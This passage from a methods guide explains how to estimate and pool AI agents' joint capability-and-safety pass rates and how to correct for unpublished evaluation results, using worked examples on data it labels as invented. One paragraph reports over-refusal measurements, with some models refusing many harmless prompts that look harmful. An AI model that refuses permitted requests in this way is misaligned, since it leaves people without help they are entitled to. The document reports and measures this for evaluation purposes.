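Extra runs narrowed the model's interval around an estimate that was still about 6 points too high. When the simulated data followed the pattern the model assumes, the model's lower limit was correct 94% to 96% of the time. The linear program's minimum was correct in all 1,600 simulations.

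The 33.0% pattern was the least favourable one that fitted the pairwise data, so a fitted model may do much better on real results, but the analyst cannot tell from the same data whether it has. When only the separate rates for two criteria are available, there is no pairwise overlap to fit, so the model's estimate of the joint rate comes entirely from its assumptions.

### A correlation from other models

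Another shortcut is to use a correlation between safety and capability from a published comparison of models as φ. Such correlations can be very unstable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audited four agent-safety benchmarks, mostly on models from 2024 and 2025. It compared how often a model recognised harmless agent behaviour as harmless on R-Judge with how little of a harmful task the model carried out on AgentHarm. The rank correlation between these scores was −0.64 across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but +0.02 across eighteen models.

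About a quarter of random groups of seven from those eighteen models had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Even the correlation for all eighteen was fragile, ranging from −0.22 to +0.39 depending on which company's models were left out.

Both of these are safety scores, so their correlation would not show how safety relates to capability, even if it were stable. Wang and colleagues also compared AgentHarm scores with success on customer-service tasks across 19 models. After adjusting for the models' general knowledge, the correlation was −0.23 (95% interval −0.79 to +0.23). AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it is unable to do the task.

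A more basic problem is that the formula needs the correlation across runs of one model, while a correlation between models describes whether models with high capability scores also tend to have high safety scores. The two correlations can have opposite signs. Among the three financial agents that Zhu and colleagues tested, DeepSeek had the lowest score on both checks, so the scores tended to rise together across agents. Within each agent, however, the claims that failed one check almost never failed the other.

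Using φ = −0.64 for Report C would give 42.4 joint passes, but at least 44 of its runs must have passed both criteria. When both separate rates are 94%, φ can only be between −0.06 and 1.

A correlation across runs of a different model is the right kind of quantity, but it may not carry over either. On the same household-planning tasks in BeSafe-Bench, φ was 0.36 for Qwen3-VL, 0.22 for GPT-5 and zero for RoboBrain. Models may differ in this way partly because some are far more cautious than others. When Wang and colleagues gave models harmless prompts that look harmful, Claude 3 Haiku refused 60%, o3-mini refused 30%, and no other model refused more than 15%.

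### Publish the four counts

For two criteria, evaluators can publish a two-by-two count of the runs that passed both, only capability, only safety, or neither. Readers can then calculate the observed joint rate instead of bounding it or assuming that the criteria are independent, though the observed rate still has chance error. The count also shows whether the other runs failed on capability, safety or both, which the joint rate alone does not.

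When a report gives the number of runs and both separate rates, any one of the four counts gives the other three. If Report C said that the agent completed exactly one request unsafely, the number of joint passes would be 47 − 1 = 46. The remaining four runs would be one unsafe success, one safe failure and two unsafe failures.

Even one example in an appendix can narrow the range of possible joint passes. In Report C, a transcript of one unsafe success would lower the maximum from 47 to 46, and a transcript of a run that failed both criteria would raise the minimum from 44 to 45.

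## Combine a few reports without hiding their differences

Combining reports narrows the interval, but only makes sense if they measure the same rate. Suppose one report has 35 joint passes in 50 runs of version 1 of a model, and another has 45 in 50 runs of version 2. The combined rate is 80%, but the observed rates are 70% for version 1 and 90% for version 2. The same problem arises when reports differ in safeguards, tools, pass criteria or target populations. An analyst should give a separate rate for each such report.

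*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how the meaning of "pass" can vary within one project. Government institutes from several countries tested two agents for fraud and data leaks in nine languages. When a user asked for something malicious, the agent passed only by refusing. When an ordinary task contained a planted instruction, the agent passed if the attack failed, but not if it refused the task outright. When a request was vague, it could pass by asking for clarification. An average over all three would depend heavily on how many tasks of each kind the organisers chose. The organisers also rewrote some tasks from chat benchmarks, changing "write instructions to do x" to "do x", so their results should not be pooled with scores from the original benchmarks.

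In the invented data set, Reports A, B and C all cover the same version of model M with the same safeguards, tools and rules. Each evaluator drew its own sample of customer-service requests and did its own grading. The reports are similar enough to combine, but their true rates may still differ. Statisticians call differences in true rates heterogeneity.

### Simple pooling

The simplest method adds up the joint passes xᵢ and the runs nᵢ of all the reports:

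pooled rate = Σxᵢ / Σnᵢ.

Report C published only separate safety and capability rates, which are consistent with 44 to 47 joint passes. With the lowest count, the total is 18 + 27 + 44 = 89 joint passes in 100 runs. The 95% Wilson interval is about 81% to 94%, so the model seems to meet the company's 80% requirement.

This interval treats the 100 runs as independent draws with one common pass rate. But runs in the same report share an evaluator, a grader and a sample of requests, so they may resemble each other more than runs from different reports. Assume a correlation of 0.05 within reports. The average report has 33.3 runs, so the effective sample size is about

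100 / (1 + 32.3 × 0.05) = 38.

With 38 runs, the Wilson formula gives an interval of about 75% to 96%, whose lower end is now below 80%. This is only an approximation. Allowing for the reports' unequal sizes lowers the effective sample size to 35, but the rounded interval stays the same.

At an average of 89%, a correlation as small as 0.05 means that the true rates of different reports typically vary by about 7 percentage points. Even a correlation of about 0.01 would lower the bottom of the interval to 80%. Using Report C's highest possible count brings the total to 92 joint passes, but with a correlation of 0.05 the rough interval is 79% to 97%, which still extends below 80%.

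### A random-effects binomial model

A random-effects model estimates the differences between reports instead of assuming a value for them. It works on the logit scale, where a rate θ becomes ln(θ/(1 − θ)). Logits can take any value, so the model never produces a rate below 0% or above 100%. The calculation has four steps:

1. Give each report its own true rate θᵢ, and treat its count as binomial: xᵢ ~ Binomial(nᵢ, θᵢ).
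2. Describe the true rates as scattered around a common centre: logit(θᵢ) = μ + uᵢ, where uᵢ ~ Normal(0, τ²).
3. Find the values of μ and τ that make the observed counts most probable, averaging over all possible values of uᵢ.
4. Convert μ back to a percentage.

Here τ measures the heterogeneity. If τ is zero, the model reduces to simple pooling.

For the invented data, the best-fitting τ is exactly zero, because rates of 90%, 90% and 88% are closer together than chance alone would usually make them. The more elaborate model therefore gives the same estimate as adding up the counts, 89%, and the usual interval is 81% to 94%.

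This zero is weak evidence that the true rates are the same. Cochran's Q adds up the squared gaps between each report and the average, measured in units of chance error. With three reports and no real differences, Q averages 2. The popular DerSimonian-Laird method sets τ to zero whenever Q is 2 or less, and here Q is 0.10. But even if the true rates varied by 7 points, three reports of these sizes would give a Q below 2 about a third of the time.

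The usual interval also treats the estimated τ as if it were known. Haghnejad and Farahati (2024) warn in *An Overview of Meta-Analytic Methods for Economic Research* that this often makes the interval too narrow, particularly when there are few studies.

### Normal approximations and the double arcsine

Many reviews use a two-step method instead of the binomial model. They first transform each report's rate and treat the result as normally distributed with a known variance. They then average the transformed rates, giving more weight to more precise reports.

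On the logit scale, the variance of a report's rate is approximately 1/x + 1/(n − x), so the report's weight depends on its result. If Report A had 20 joint passes in 20 runs, its logit would be infinite, and the usual remedy is to add 0.5 to both passes and failures. Its weight would then be about 0.5, roughly a quarter of the 1.8 it gets with the actual 18 of 20. The two-step estimate for all three reports would be 89.6%, although 91 of the 100 runs were joint passes.

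The Freeman-Tukey double arcsine avoids this problem by using

y = arcsin √(x/(n + 1)) + arcsin √((x + 1)/(n + 1)),

whose variance is approximately 1/(n + 0.5) and does not depend on the number of passes. It has become increasingly popular, according to Lin and Xu (2020), in *Arcsine‐based transformations for meta‐analysis of proportions*, but they advise against using it to combine studies. Converting the average back to a percentage requires a single sample size for the whole collection, and there is no clear way to choose one.

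Schwarzer, Chemaitelly and colleagues (2019), in *Seriously misleading results using inverse of Freeman‐Tukey double arcsine transformation in meta‐analysis*, found a case where this went badly wrong. They combined five studies of hepatitis C in Nepal, which ranged from 29 people to more than 200,000. These are their random-effects results:

| Method | Infections per 1,000 people | 95% interval |
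|---|---|---|
| Double arcsine | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 |
| Single arcsine | 1.94 | 1.76 to 2.13 |
| Logit with normal approximation | 4.27 | 1.29 to 14.01 |
| Binomial random-effects model | 1.95 | 1.78 to 2.14 |

The double arcsine transformation gave a rate of exactly zero, lower than in any of the five studies. The cause was the customary use of the harmonic mean as the sample size, which was only 85 here. The result would have been 1.96 with the arithmetic mean and 1.59 with the geometric mean.

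The logit approximation failed for another reason. The two smallest studies had one infection each in fewer than 50 people, and the normal approximation made their results look much more precise than they were. Their high rates then looked like real differences between studies, so the method overestimated τ and more than doubled the estimated infection rate. The binomial model estimated τ as zero.

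The sample sizes in this case were unusually extreme, and we cannot tell from one case how often each method fails. Three reports of 20, 30 and 50 runs would not produce a zero this way, but they are small enough that the normal approximation could still be inaccurate. Such small collections are common. *Occurrence and Severity of Mental Health Disorders Among Patients*, a medical review, applied the double arcsine transformation and the DerSimonian-Laird method to every outcome with at least two studies.

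Lin and Xu recommend binomial random-effects models or Bayesian models, but warn that the software may fail to reach a stable answer with fewer than about ten studies or events. Two-step methods may still produce a number then, but it can be badly biased. Their paper is a review of methods, so it does not give the coverage an analyst could expect from three reports. Bowyer and colleagues' beta-binomial model did well in the closest simulations, but those covered groups of questions within one evaluation, not separate reports.

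### A Bayesian hierarchical model

A Bayesian hierarchical model also gives each report its own rate, but it adds a prior for the average rate and another for the size of the differences. It averages over all plausible values of τ instead of using only the best-fitting one. This matters with three reports, because the best-fitting value may be zero even though much larger values fit almost as well.

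A convenient version is the beta-binomial model, here with reports in place of tasks. Its formulas are

xᵢ ~ Binomial(nᵢ, θᵢ) and θᵢ ~ Beta(mφ, (1 − m)φ),

where m is the average rate across reports and 1/(φ + 1) is the correlation within them.

For given values of m and φ, the model estimates each report's own rate as

(xᵢ + mφ) / (nᵢ + φ).

This is known as partial pooling. It has the same effect as adding φ runs at the average rate to each report, so the estimates for small reports move further towards the average than those for large ones. At a correlation of 0.05, φ is 19. If the average rate is 89%, the estimate for a report with 14 joint passes in 20 runs would move from 70% to 79%. For a report of 50 runs that also had a 70% pass rate, it would move to 75%.

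The method relies on the reports having something in common, so that each one helps to correct the chance error in the others. Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, used the same principle to compare older machine-learning programs. Analysing all the data sets jointly gave a smaller estimation error than averaging the results on each one separately.

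Partial pooling also depends on φ, about which three reports reveal very little. The table compares how probable the three invented results are under five correlations, after averaging over all possible average rates:

| Correlation within reports | Typical spread of true rates at an 89% average | Probability of the data, relative to no correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | 4 points | 0.62 |
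| 0.05 | 7 points | 0.38 |
| 0.10 | 10 points | 0.23 |
| 0.20 | 14 points | 0.11 |

The three results agree about as closely as they could, yet they favour no differences over a 7-point spread by only 2.6 to 1. An analyst with good reasons to expect such a spread should not give up that belief because of these data. The prior therefore strongly influences the answer.

A narrow prior treats correlations of 0, 0.02 and 0.05 as equally plausible, which might suit evaluators who followed one detailed protocol. A wide prior treats 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 as equally plausible, which might suit evaluators who wrote their own tasks. Both priors are uniform over the average rate.

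| Method (invented data, 89 of 100) | 95% interval for the average rate | Probability that the average is at least 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pooling | 81% to 94% | Not calculated |
| Effective sample size of 38 | 75% to 96% | Not calculated |
| Beta-binomial, narrow prior | 78% to 94% | 95% |
| Beta-binomial, wide prior | 72% to 94% | 89% |

With the correlation fixed at 0.05, the beta-binomial interval is 74.6% to 94.5%, so the effective-sample-size shortcut works well here, although its upper end is slightly too high. Its main weakness is that it requires a single chosen correlation. The two priors allow for several correlations, and both of their intervals extend below 80%.

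An analyst should choose the prior before fitting the model, explain it in percentage points and show the result under at least one alternative. Results from similar models are a good basis for the choice. If earlier customer-service agents' scores varied by no more than 3 points across evaluators, the narrow prior is easier to defend. If they varied by 15 points, even the wide prior may allow for too little variation.

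### HiBayES

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute introduce a set of hierarchical Bayesian models for AI evaluations, with a software package and three demonstrations. The basic model treats the number of correct answers on each group of tasks as binomial and lets the groups' success rates vary around an overall mean on the logit scale. It can include further levels, such as several benchmarks within a subject or several models taking the same tests.

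In one demonstration of HiBayES, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Its estimated success rates were 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). Pooling all the answers would give about 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning questions. HiBayES instead gave an overall rate midway between the two subjects' rates, with a much wider interval.

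The right overall rate depends on how much of each kind of work a company has. Whatever the mix, thousands of runs cannot make up for having only two subjects.

Luettgau and colleagues also compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. Ordinary t-tests and the hierarchical model gave similar results, with GPT-4o ahead on one coding benchmark and one reasoning benchmark. Luettgau and colleagues see an advantage in the hierarchical model because it shows how large each difference is, but an ordinary confidence interval for the difference would show that too.

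The choice of statistical model made more difference on GAIA, a test for agents with 165 tasks. Four AI models made about ten attempts per task in each setting, giving 11,650 observations. On most tasks the attempts either all succeeded or all failed, so a beta-binomial model fitted better than a plain binomial one. It also fitted better than a model that ignored the agents' reasoning effort. More effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty but did not clearly help o1 on hard tasks.

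The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* summary presents the method as a way to get reliable results from smaller and cheaper evaluations. The demonstrations do not test this directly, because the true rates were unknown and nobody could check how often the intervals contained them. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) offers some further support. It compares hierarchical models with simple intervals and two kinds of bootstrap. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that resampled whole groups. This stability does not show that the estimates are accurate, because a strong prior can keep an estimate stable even when it is wrong.

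The priors in HiBayES need care when there are only a few small reports. In the first demonstration, the prior on the spread between subjects is half-normal with a scale of 0.1 in logits. At an average rate of 89%, this gives a 95% probability that the spread is below about 2 percentage points. The prior on the overall mean is centred on 50%, with most of its probability between roughly 10% and 90%. Thousands of answers easily outweigh both priors, but with the 100 invented runs, the prior on the spread would almost rule out the 7-point spread discussed above, and the prior on the mean would pull the average down by nearly 2 points.

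Luettgau and colleagues also propose treating two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies inside the other's. This rule is unreliable for small reports. Report A's Wilson interval of 70% to 97% contains Report B's interval of 74% to 97%, but the true rates could easily be 10 points apart. A better test calculates an interval for the difference and checks whether it excludes every difference large enough to matter.

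### The average rate and the rate in a new setting

The average rate describes how well model M does across many settings, such as all the companies that might use it. A company deciding whether to use M needs the rate in one new setting, its own. That rate is harder to predict because it may be above or below the average.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* separates the two sources of uncertainty for tasks within a benchmark, and the same formula works for equally weighted reports. If s is the standard deviation of the true rates, v is the average chance variance within a report and k is the number of reports, then

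variance of the average = (s² + v) / k.

More runs per report reduce v but leave s unchanged. With three reports and a true spread of 7 points, more runs cannot bring the typical error of the average below 7/√3, or about 4 points; that requires more reports.

For a new setting, even endless reports would leave the full spread of 7 points. A common formula for a 95% prediction interval on the logit scale is

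μ ± t × √(τ² + SE²),

where SE is the standard error of μ and t comes from a t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom. With three reports, t is 12.7 instead of the usual 1.96. The invented data then give an interval of 12% to 99.8%, even though the estimate of τ is zero. The formula is hardly usable with so few reports, but the width is a fair warning about how little they reveal of the differences between settings.

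The Bayesian model gives a more useful answer because its prior limits how large the differences can be. It draws an average rate and a correlation from their updated distributions, then draws a new setting's rate from the resulting beta distribution, and repeats this many times.

| Prior (invented data) | Average rate is below 80% | New setting's rate is below 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 5% | 9% |
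| Wide | 11% | 13% |

If the correlation were known to be 0.05, the probabilities would be 13% for the average and 24% for a new setting. They are lower under the two priors because both give substantial weight to there being no difference between settings.

These predictions apply only if the new setting resembles the reported settings as much as they resemble each other. If all three evaluators used requests in English, their results are weak evidence of how often the model would pass in a call centre that works in Korean. The company should then treat the combined estimate as background and run its own test.

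## Correct for results that were not published

The estimate of 89% for model M comes from 100 published runs, but another 100 were planned for Tests D and E. The simplest corrections require only the number of missing runs. Others assume a rule for which results get published. In the most complex corrections, the analyst tries to infer that rule from the published results. These complex corrections require far more than three reports, and statisticians designed most of them to compare two treatments, not to estimate a pass rate.

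### Bounds and tipping points

Suppose the company learns that the evaluators finished both tests but won't release the results. The published runs contain 89 to 92 joint passes, depending on Report C. If none of the 100 unpublished runs was a joint pass, the rate over all 200 runs is at least 89/200, or 44.5%. If all 100 were, the rate is at most 192/200, or 96%. These bounds hold whatever the evaluators' reasons for not publishing, but they apply only to these 200 runs and don't account for chance error.

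That range is too wide to settle much, so it helps to work backwards from the decision and find the tipping point, which is the value an unreported result would need for the decision to change. The company requires 80%, or 160 joint passes in 200 runs. To reach that total, the unpublished runs must include 160 − 89 = 71 joint passes if Report C's count is at its lowest, or 68 if it is at its highest.

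The company can now ask whether Tests D and E could have had a pass rate below 71%. Bad luck is unlikely to explain a rate that low, because if the true rate were 89% in every test, 70 or fewer joint passes in 100 runs would happen less than once in 100,000 tries. Either the unpublished tests would have to be harder than the published ones, or the published results would have to be unusually lucky. A stricter company might want the whole 95% Wilson interval to be above 80%, which would raise the tipping point to 83%.

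The bounds and the tipping point depend heavily on what happened to each test. If the evaluators finished Test D but cancelled Test E before the first run, only 50 results are missing. The bounds then narrow to 59–95%, and the tipping point is 31 joint passes in 50 runs.

Sometimes nobody knows how many runs are missing. An analyst can then assume a pass rate u for the missing runs and calculate how many of them the published result can absorb. With x joint passes in n published runs and a required rate r, the largest number is

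M = (x − rn) / (r − u),

which for the invented data is 9 / (0.8 − u).

| Assumed pass rate in the missing runs (invented data) | Most missing runs that keep the total at 80% or higher |
|---|---|
| 0% | 11 |
| 50% | 30 |
| 60% | 45 |
| 70% | 90 |
| 75% | 180 |

Twelve hidden failures would therefore be enough to take the model below the required rate.

### Weight results by their chance of publication

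If an analyst knows how likely each kind of result was to be published, they can weight the published results to account for the unpublished ones. For example, suppose people post single runs of an agent online, including every joint pass but only a quarter of the failures, and 80% of the posted runs are joint passes. Out of 100 posted runs, 80 are joint passes and 20 are failures. Those 20 represent 80 failures in total, so the joint pass rate among all runs is 80 out of 160, or 50%.

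In general, if s is the published share of favourable results, a is the chance that a favourable result appears and b is the chance that an unfavourable one does, then

true share = (s/a) / (s/a + (1 − s)/b).

Only the ratio of a to b matters, so chances of 40% and 10% would also give 50%. But the answer changes a lot with that ratio. If half of the failures appeared, the true share would be 67%, and if a tenth did, it would be 29%. The formula also works for whole reports, but it then gives the share of favourable reports, which is not a pass rate.

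The ratio can sometimes be measured by repeating published experiments, as Andrews and Kasy (2017) show in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*. Suppose someone reruns a large set of published evaluations with the same number of runs and publishes every rerun. If publication did not depend on the result, a first result above 80% followed by a rerun below 80% should be as common as the reverse. If 20 pairs fall from above 80% to below it and 5 rise, first results below 80% were about a quarter as likely to be published as those above. The method should suit AI evaluations, because rerunning a benchmark usually costs much less than repeating an experiment on people.

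Andrews and Kasy applied this approach to replications in experimental economics and psychology. They estimated that statistically significant results were over 30 times more likely to be published than insignificant ones. In research on minimum wages, where they had no replications and used a different method, significant findings of job losses were about three times more likely to be published than insignificant ones. A ratio borrowed from another field could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten.

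Weighting also fails when one kind of result is never published. All three invented reports give figures above 80%, so there is no unfavourable report to count four times, and the weighted share of favourable reports stays at 100%.

### Apply a publication rule to the counts

An analyst can still ask how likely the published counts would be under an assumed publication rule. If θ is the true pass rate, f(x | θ) is the ordinary binomial probability of x joint passes, and w(x) is the chance that an evaluator publishes that result, then

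P(x | published) = w(x) f(x | θ) / Σ w(k) f(k | θ),

where the sum runs over all possible counts k. The corrected estimate is the θ that makes the published counts most probable. This is the binomial version of a formula that Andrews and Kasy give for continuous results.

The invented teams in the first section published only if at least 16 of their 20 runs were joint passes. These are the averages such a rule would produce:

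| True pass rate (invented data) | Average published rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 81.3% |
| 60% | 82.0% |
| 70% | 83.2% |
| 80% | 85.5% |
| 90% | 90.8% |

The correction is unstable at lower true rates because the published average barely changes with the true rate there. If the published average were 82% instead of 83%, the corrected rate would fall from about 70% to 60%, and with three reports a one-point difference is well within chance error. At true rates close to 90%, the rule has little effect because most results pass the filter anyway.

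Assuming that results are published only at 80% or above lowers the estimate for Reports A, B and C from 89% to about 88%, using the lowest count for Report C. The lower end of the 95% interval falls to about 79%. The correction is small because all three reported results are well above 80%, and a much worse model would seldom produce three results that high.

Information about the missing tests has a much larger effect. Suppose the company learns that the evaluators finished Tests D and E but withheld the results because each was below 80%. The analyst can multiply the probability of the published counts by the probability that two tests of 50 runs both fall below 80%. The estimate then drops to about 82%, with an interval of roughly 76% to 87%. The answer is the same if evaluators publish some of their unfavourable results, provided they always publish the favourable ones.

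This calculation assumes that the true rate is the same in all five tests. It also depends on why some results were not published. If evaluators withheld them for reasons unrelated to the outcomes, the estimate would stay at 89%.

### Correct the best of several tries

A developer may run the same test several times and publish the best result. If the tries are independent and have the same true rate, the chance that the best of m results is no higher than x is

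P(best ≤ x) = F(x)^m,

where F(x) is the binomial probability that a single test gives x or fewer joint passes.

If a system with a true joint pass rate of 80% is tested ten times, with 50 independent runs in each test, the best of the ten results will average about 88%. With two tests the average is 83%, with three 85%, and with twenty 90%. Most of the inflation comes from the first few tests, so a rough count of the tests is often good enough for a correction.

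The formula can also work backward from a published result to the true pass rate. If the published result is 44 joint passes in 50 runs (88%), the ordinary exact interval is 76% to 95%. If that result was the best of ten tries, the corrected interval is 70% to 86%, which is entirely below the published rate. When a report doesn't say how many tries there were, the analyst can show the interval for one, three and ten.

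If the developer compared ten different variants, the best one may really be better, and this correction would subtract too much. Tries on the same tasks also tend to have similar results, so the best of them will stand out less than the formula predicts. An evaluator can avoid both problems by running the chosen variant again on new tasks and publishing that result.

### Funnel plots and trim-and-fill

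The remaining methods use the published results themselves to detect selection. Many start from a funnel plot, which shows each study's estimate against its precision. Small studies scatter widely and large ones cluster near the average, so the points should form a symmetric funnel. If small studies with unfavourable results are missing, one side of the wide end will have fewer points.

Trim-and-fill tries to restore the missing side. It first ranks the n studies by their distance from the average and adds up the ranks of those on the fuller side. If that sum is T, the estimated number of missing studies is

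k = (4T − n(n + 1)) / (2n − 1).

With ten studies, T averages 27.5 when no studies are missing, which gives k = 0. If T is 41, k is 2.8, or about three. The method removes the three most extreme studies on the fuller side, recalculates the average, and repeats these steps until k stops changing. It then puts the removed studies back, adds a mirror image of each on the other side, and averages everything.

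Trim-and-fill mainly assumes that the missing studies are the most extreme ones on one side. In *Empirical likelihood meta analysis with publication bias correction under Copas-like selection model*, a paper on a rival method, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) cite simulations in which trim-and-fill often indicated missing studies when there were none. Chance alone can make a funnel plot lopsided, especially with only a handful of studies.

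### Regression on the standard error

PET and PEESE use the same pattern in a regression. If selection exaggerates small studies more than large ones, published estimates should rise with the standard error. PET fits the line

estimate = b₀ + b₁ × SE,

and PEESE replaces SE with SE². Both give precise studies more weight, and both use b₀, the predicted result of an infinitely large study, as the corrected estimate. PET-PEESE, the combined method, uses PET to test whether b₀ differs from zero and switches to PEESE if it does. Egger's test, a popular check for selection, looks for the same relationship between estimates and standard errors.

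According to Andrews and Kasy, such regressions can validly test for selection if true effects are unrelated to standard errors. But with selection, the relationship between estimates and standard errors is generally curved, so a straight line's value at a standard error of zero is a biased estimate of the true average.

A more basic problem is that a pass rate's standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), depends on the rate itself. For example, three unselected reports of 20 runs each, with 14, 16 and 18 joint passes, would have standard errors of 10.2, 8.9 and 6.7 percentage points. The higher results look more precise only because they are closer to 100%. PET extends this false trend and gives a "corrected" pass rate of 126%, while PEESE gives 105%.

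On the logit scale, PET errs in the opposite direction. The standard error there grows as the pass rate approaches 100%, so the report with the highest rate looks the least precise, as if selection had exaggerated it. PET then gives a corrected rate of 16%. The same three results therefore give 126% or 16% depending on the scale, even though no results are missing.

The same artefact can affect how people read a funnel plot. In *Sensitivity analysis for publication bias in meta-analysis of sparse data*, Hu, Zhou and Hattori (2024) plot the logits of a virus's prevalence among African blood donors. They see signs of severe publication bias, with high rates apparently missing. But for a rare infection, low rates automatically have larger standard errors on the logit scale, so at least part of that pattern would appear without any selection.

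*Reducing the biases of the conventional meta analysis of correlations*, a study of regression methods, reports that PET-PEESE works well for correlations in psychology, even though their standard error also depends on the estimate. But that dependence is much weaker for correlations than for pass rates. Raising a correlation from 0.20 to 0.35 reduces its standard error by less than a tenth, while raising a pass rate from 80% to 95% cuts it almost in half.

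An analyst who still wants a funnel plot can use the number of runs instead of the standard error. That removes the built-in trend, but it helps only if the reports differ widely in size. Even then, small reports may have different pass rates for reasons other than selective publication. For instance, evaluators may make fewer attempts at long and difficult tasks because each attempt costs more.

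### Step-weight selection models

A step-weight model divides results into groups, usually by p-value, and gives each group its own relative chance of publication. The simplest version has two groups:

w = 1 for significant results, and w = ω for the others.

The software estimates ω along with the average effect and the differences between studies. An ω of 0.25 would mean that insignificant results are a quarter as likely to be published as significant ones. Hedges and Vevea developed early versions of this model with several steps.

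Andrews and Kasy explain that the information about ω comes from comparing small studies with large ones. Without selection, the results of small studies should look like those of large ones with extra random noise. If small studies have fewer results than expected on one side of a threshold, the size of the shortfall shows how strong the selection was. The method needs studies of many sizes. It also assumes that the true effect is unrelated to the standard error, which is not the case for pass rates, for the reason just given.

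The threshold needs changing too. Standard software tests whether an effect differs from zero, but that test doesn't determine whether a pass rate gets published. An analyst might instead set the threshold at the company's 80% requirement or at a competitor's published score.

A step model can make an estimate less accurate if publication works differently from its steps. In a simulation in *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026), where half of the insignificant results were missing at random, the model estimated ω at 0.54 and recovered the true average. But in another simulation, the true effects had an unusual distribution and the chance of publication rose gradually with a study's statistical power. Selection had raised the uncorrected average to 0.13. The model estimated the direction of the selection wrongly and moved the average to 0.17, further from the true value.

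### The Copas model

The Copas model replaces the steps with a gradual rule. Li, Liu and colleagues write it as two equations:

estimateᵢ = θ + τuᵢ + sᵢεᵢ

Zᵢ = γ₁ + γ₂/sᵢ + δᵢ.

In the first equation, θ is the average effect, τ is the spread of true effects, sᵢ is the study's standard error, and uᵢ and εᵢ are random. The second equation gives each study a hidden score Zᵢ, and the study is published if its score is above zero. A positive γ₂ makes precise studies more likely to be published. The bias depends on ρ, the correlation between εᵢ and δᵢ. If ρ is positive, studies with lucky results are more likely to be published, but if it is zero, luck does not affect publication and there is no bias.

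Published data often contain little information about these quantities, so the software frequently fails to find an answer. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 157 medical reviews in which the model gave a useful summary for 80% of them. Their own version also estimates the total number of studies. They developed it partly because an older method can give an interval for that total that starts below the number already published.

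Because the rule is so hard to estimate, many statisticians prefer to assume several values for it and see how much the answer changes. Hu, Zhou and Hattori do this with exact binomial probabilities. They assume that a study appears with probability

Φ(α + βt),

where t is the study's logit divided by its standard error and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The analyst chooses the overall share of studies published, from 100% down to 10%, and the software finds the best-fitting average for each share.

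In one of their examples, 18 trials compared standard catheters with catheters treated to prevent infection. At first, the treated catheters seemed to reduce bloodstream infections substantially. The finding was no longer statistically significant if 70% or fewer of all trials had been published, meaning about eight or more were missing. It looked more robust under a normal approximation, where it stayed significant with twelve trials missing.

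For a single pass rate, their t measures the distance from 50%. An analyst who suspects selection at 80% would first have to subtract the logit of 0.8. Their smallest simulated collections had 15 studies, about nine of them published. The method was less biased than the alternatives but estimated the differences between studies poorly.

*A likelihood-based sensitivity analysis for addressing publication bias in meta-analysis* (Hu, 2024) extends the approach to pairs of rates from medical tests: the share of ill people a test detects and the share of healthy people it clears. The model would not supply the missing count of runs that pass both the capability and safety criteria, because medical researchers measure their two rates on different people, while a joint pass depends on two results from the same run.

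### Robust Bayesian averaging

Robust Bayesian meta-analysis, or RoBMA, avoids choosing a single model by fitting many and averaging them. If Eₖ is the estimate from model k, then

combined estimate = Σ P(model k | data) × Eₖ,

and each model's probability depends on its prior probability and on how well it predicted the data.

The full version has 36 models, according to *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026). The models combine two options for whether there is an effect, two for whether studies differ, and nine for publication bias: no bias, PET, PEESE and six step-weight rules. *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses* (2022) lists two step-weight rules under which significant results in either direction are more likely to be published, and four under which this applies to only one direction.

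Two of the four one-directional rules have a step at a p-value of 0.50, which separates results above the comparison value from those below it. If an analyst sets that value at 80%, the step fits an evaluator who publishes whenever the observed rate is above 80%. The method would need adapting first, because its usual prior describes differences between two groups and is centred on no difference.

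The averaging can greatly change a conclusion. Before correction, a set of published experiments gave overwhelming evidence for precognition, the supposed ability to sense future events. With RoBMA, most of that evidence disappeared.

Haghnejad and Farahati report that RoBMA reduces the errors of both PET-PEESE and selection models. They also relay a warning that researchers should use selection models to show how much the answer depends on different kinds of bias, not to produce a single corrected number.

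### How the methods perform

The best evidence comes from simulations, in which researchers know the true answer. Carter and colleagues compared many of these methods in 2019 under conditions typical of psychology. *Correcting bias in meta-analyses*, a blog post by a member of that team, reports that an ordinary random-effects average did better than any correction when there was no publication bias. When there was publication bias but no real effect, both that average and trim-and-fill found an effect in almost 100% of cases. Correcting a complete record can therefore make the estimate worse, and trim-and-fill may correct far too little when results are missing.

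*Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe, 2025) combined four sets of earlier simulations, including Carter and colleagues'. Every method except RoBMA had very high rates of false positives. Bartoš helped to develop RoBMA, but the simulated data came from other researchers' studies and the results are public.

In the same benchmark, P-uniform*, another selection model, became erratic when almost every published result was favourable. With few or no insignificant results, it had too little data to estimate their chance of publication. The three invented reports would cause the same difficulty.

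Tests for selection can also miss a large amount of it. For *Z-Curve Plot*, Bartoš and Schimmack (2025) simulated 300 studies with a true average effect of 0.30. They kept each insignificant or negative result with a probability of 50%, which removed 118 studies. Egger's test gave p = 0.210 for the remaining 182, so an analyst would have found no significant sign of bias. These were the estimates:

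| Method | Estimate from the 182 studies | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random-effects average | 0.358 | 0.320 to 0.396 |
| Step-weight model | 0.308 | 0.251 to 0.361 |
| PET | 0.317 | 0.247 to 0.375 |
| RoBMA | 0.309 | 0.235 to 0.377 |

All three corrected estimates were close to the true value, while the uncorrected interval did not contain it. But this was one simulated data set, and the step-weight model assumed exactly the rule used to remove studies from it.

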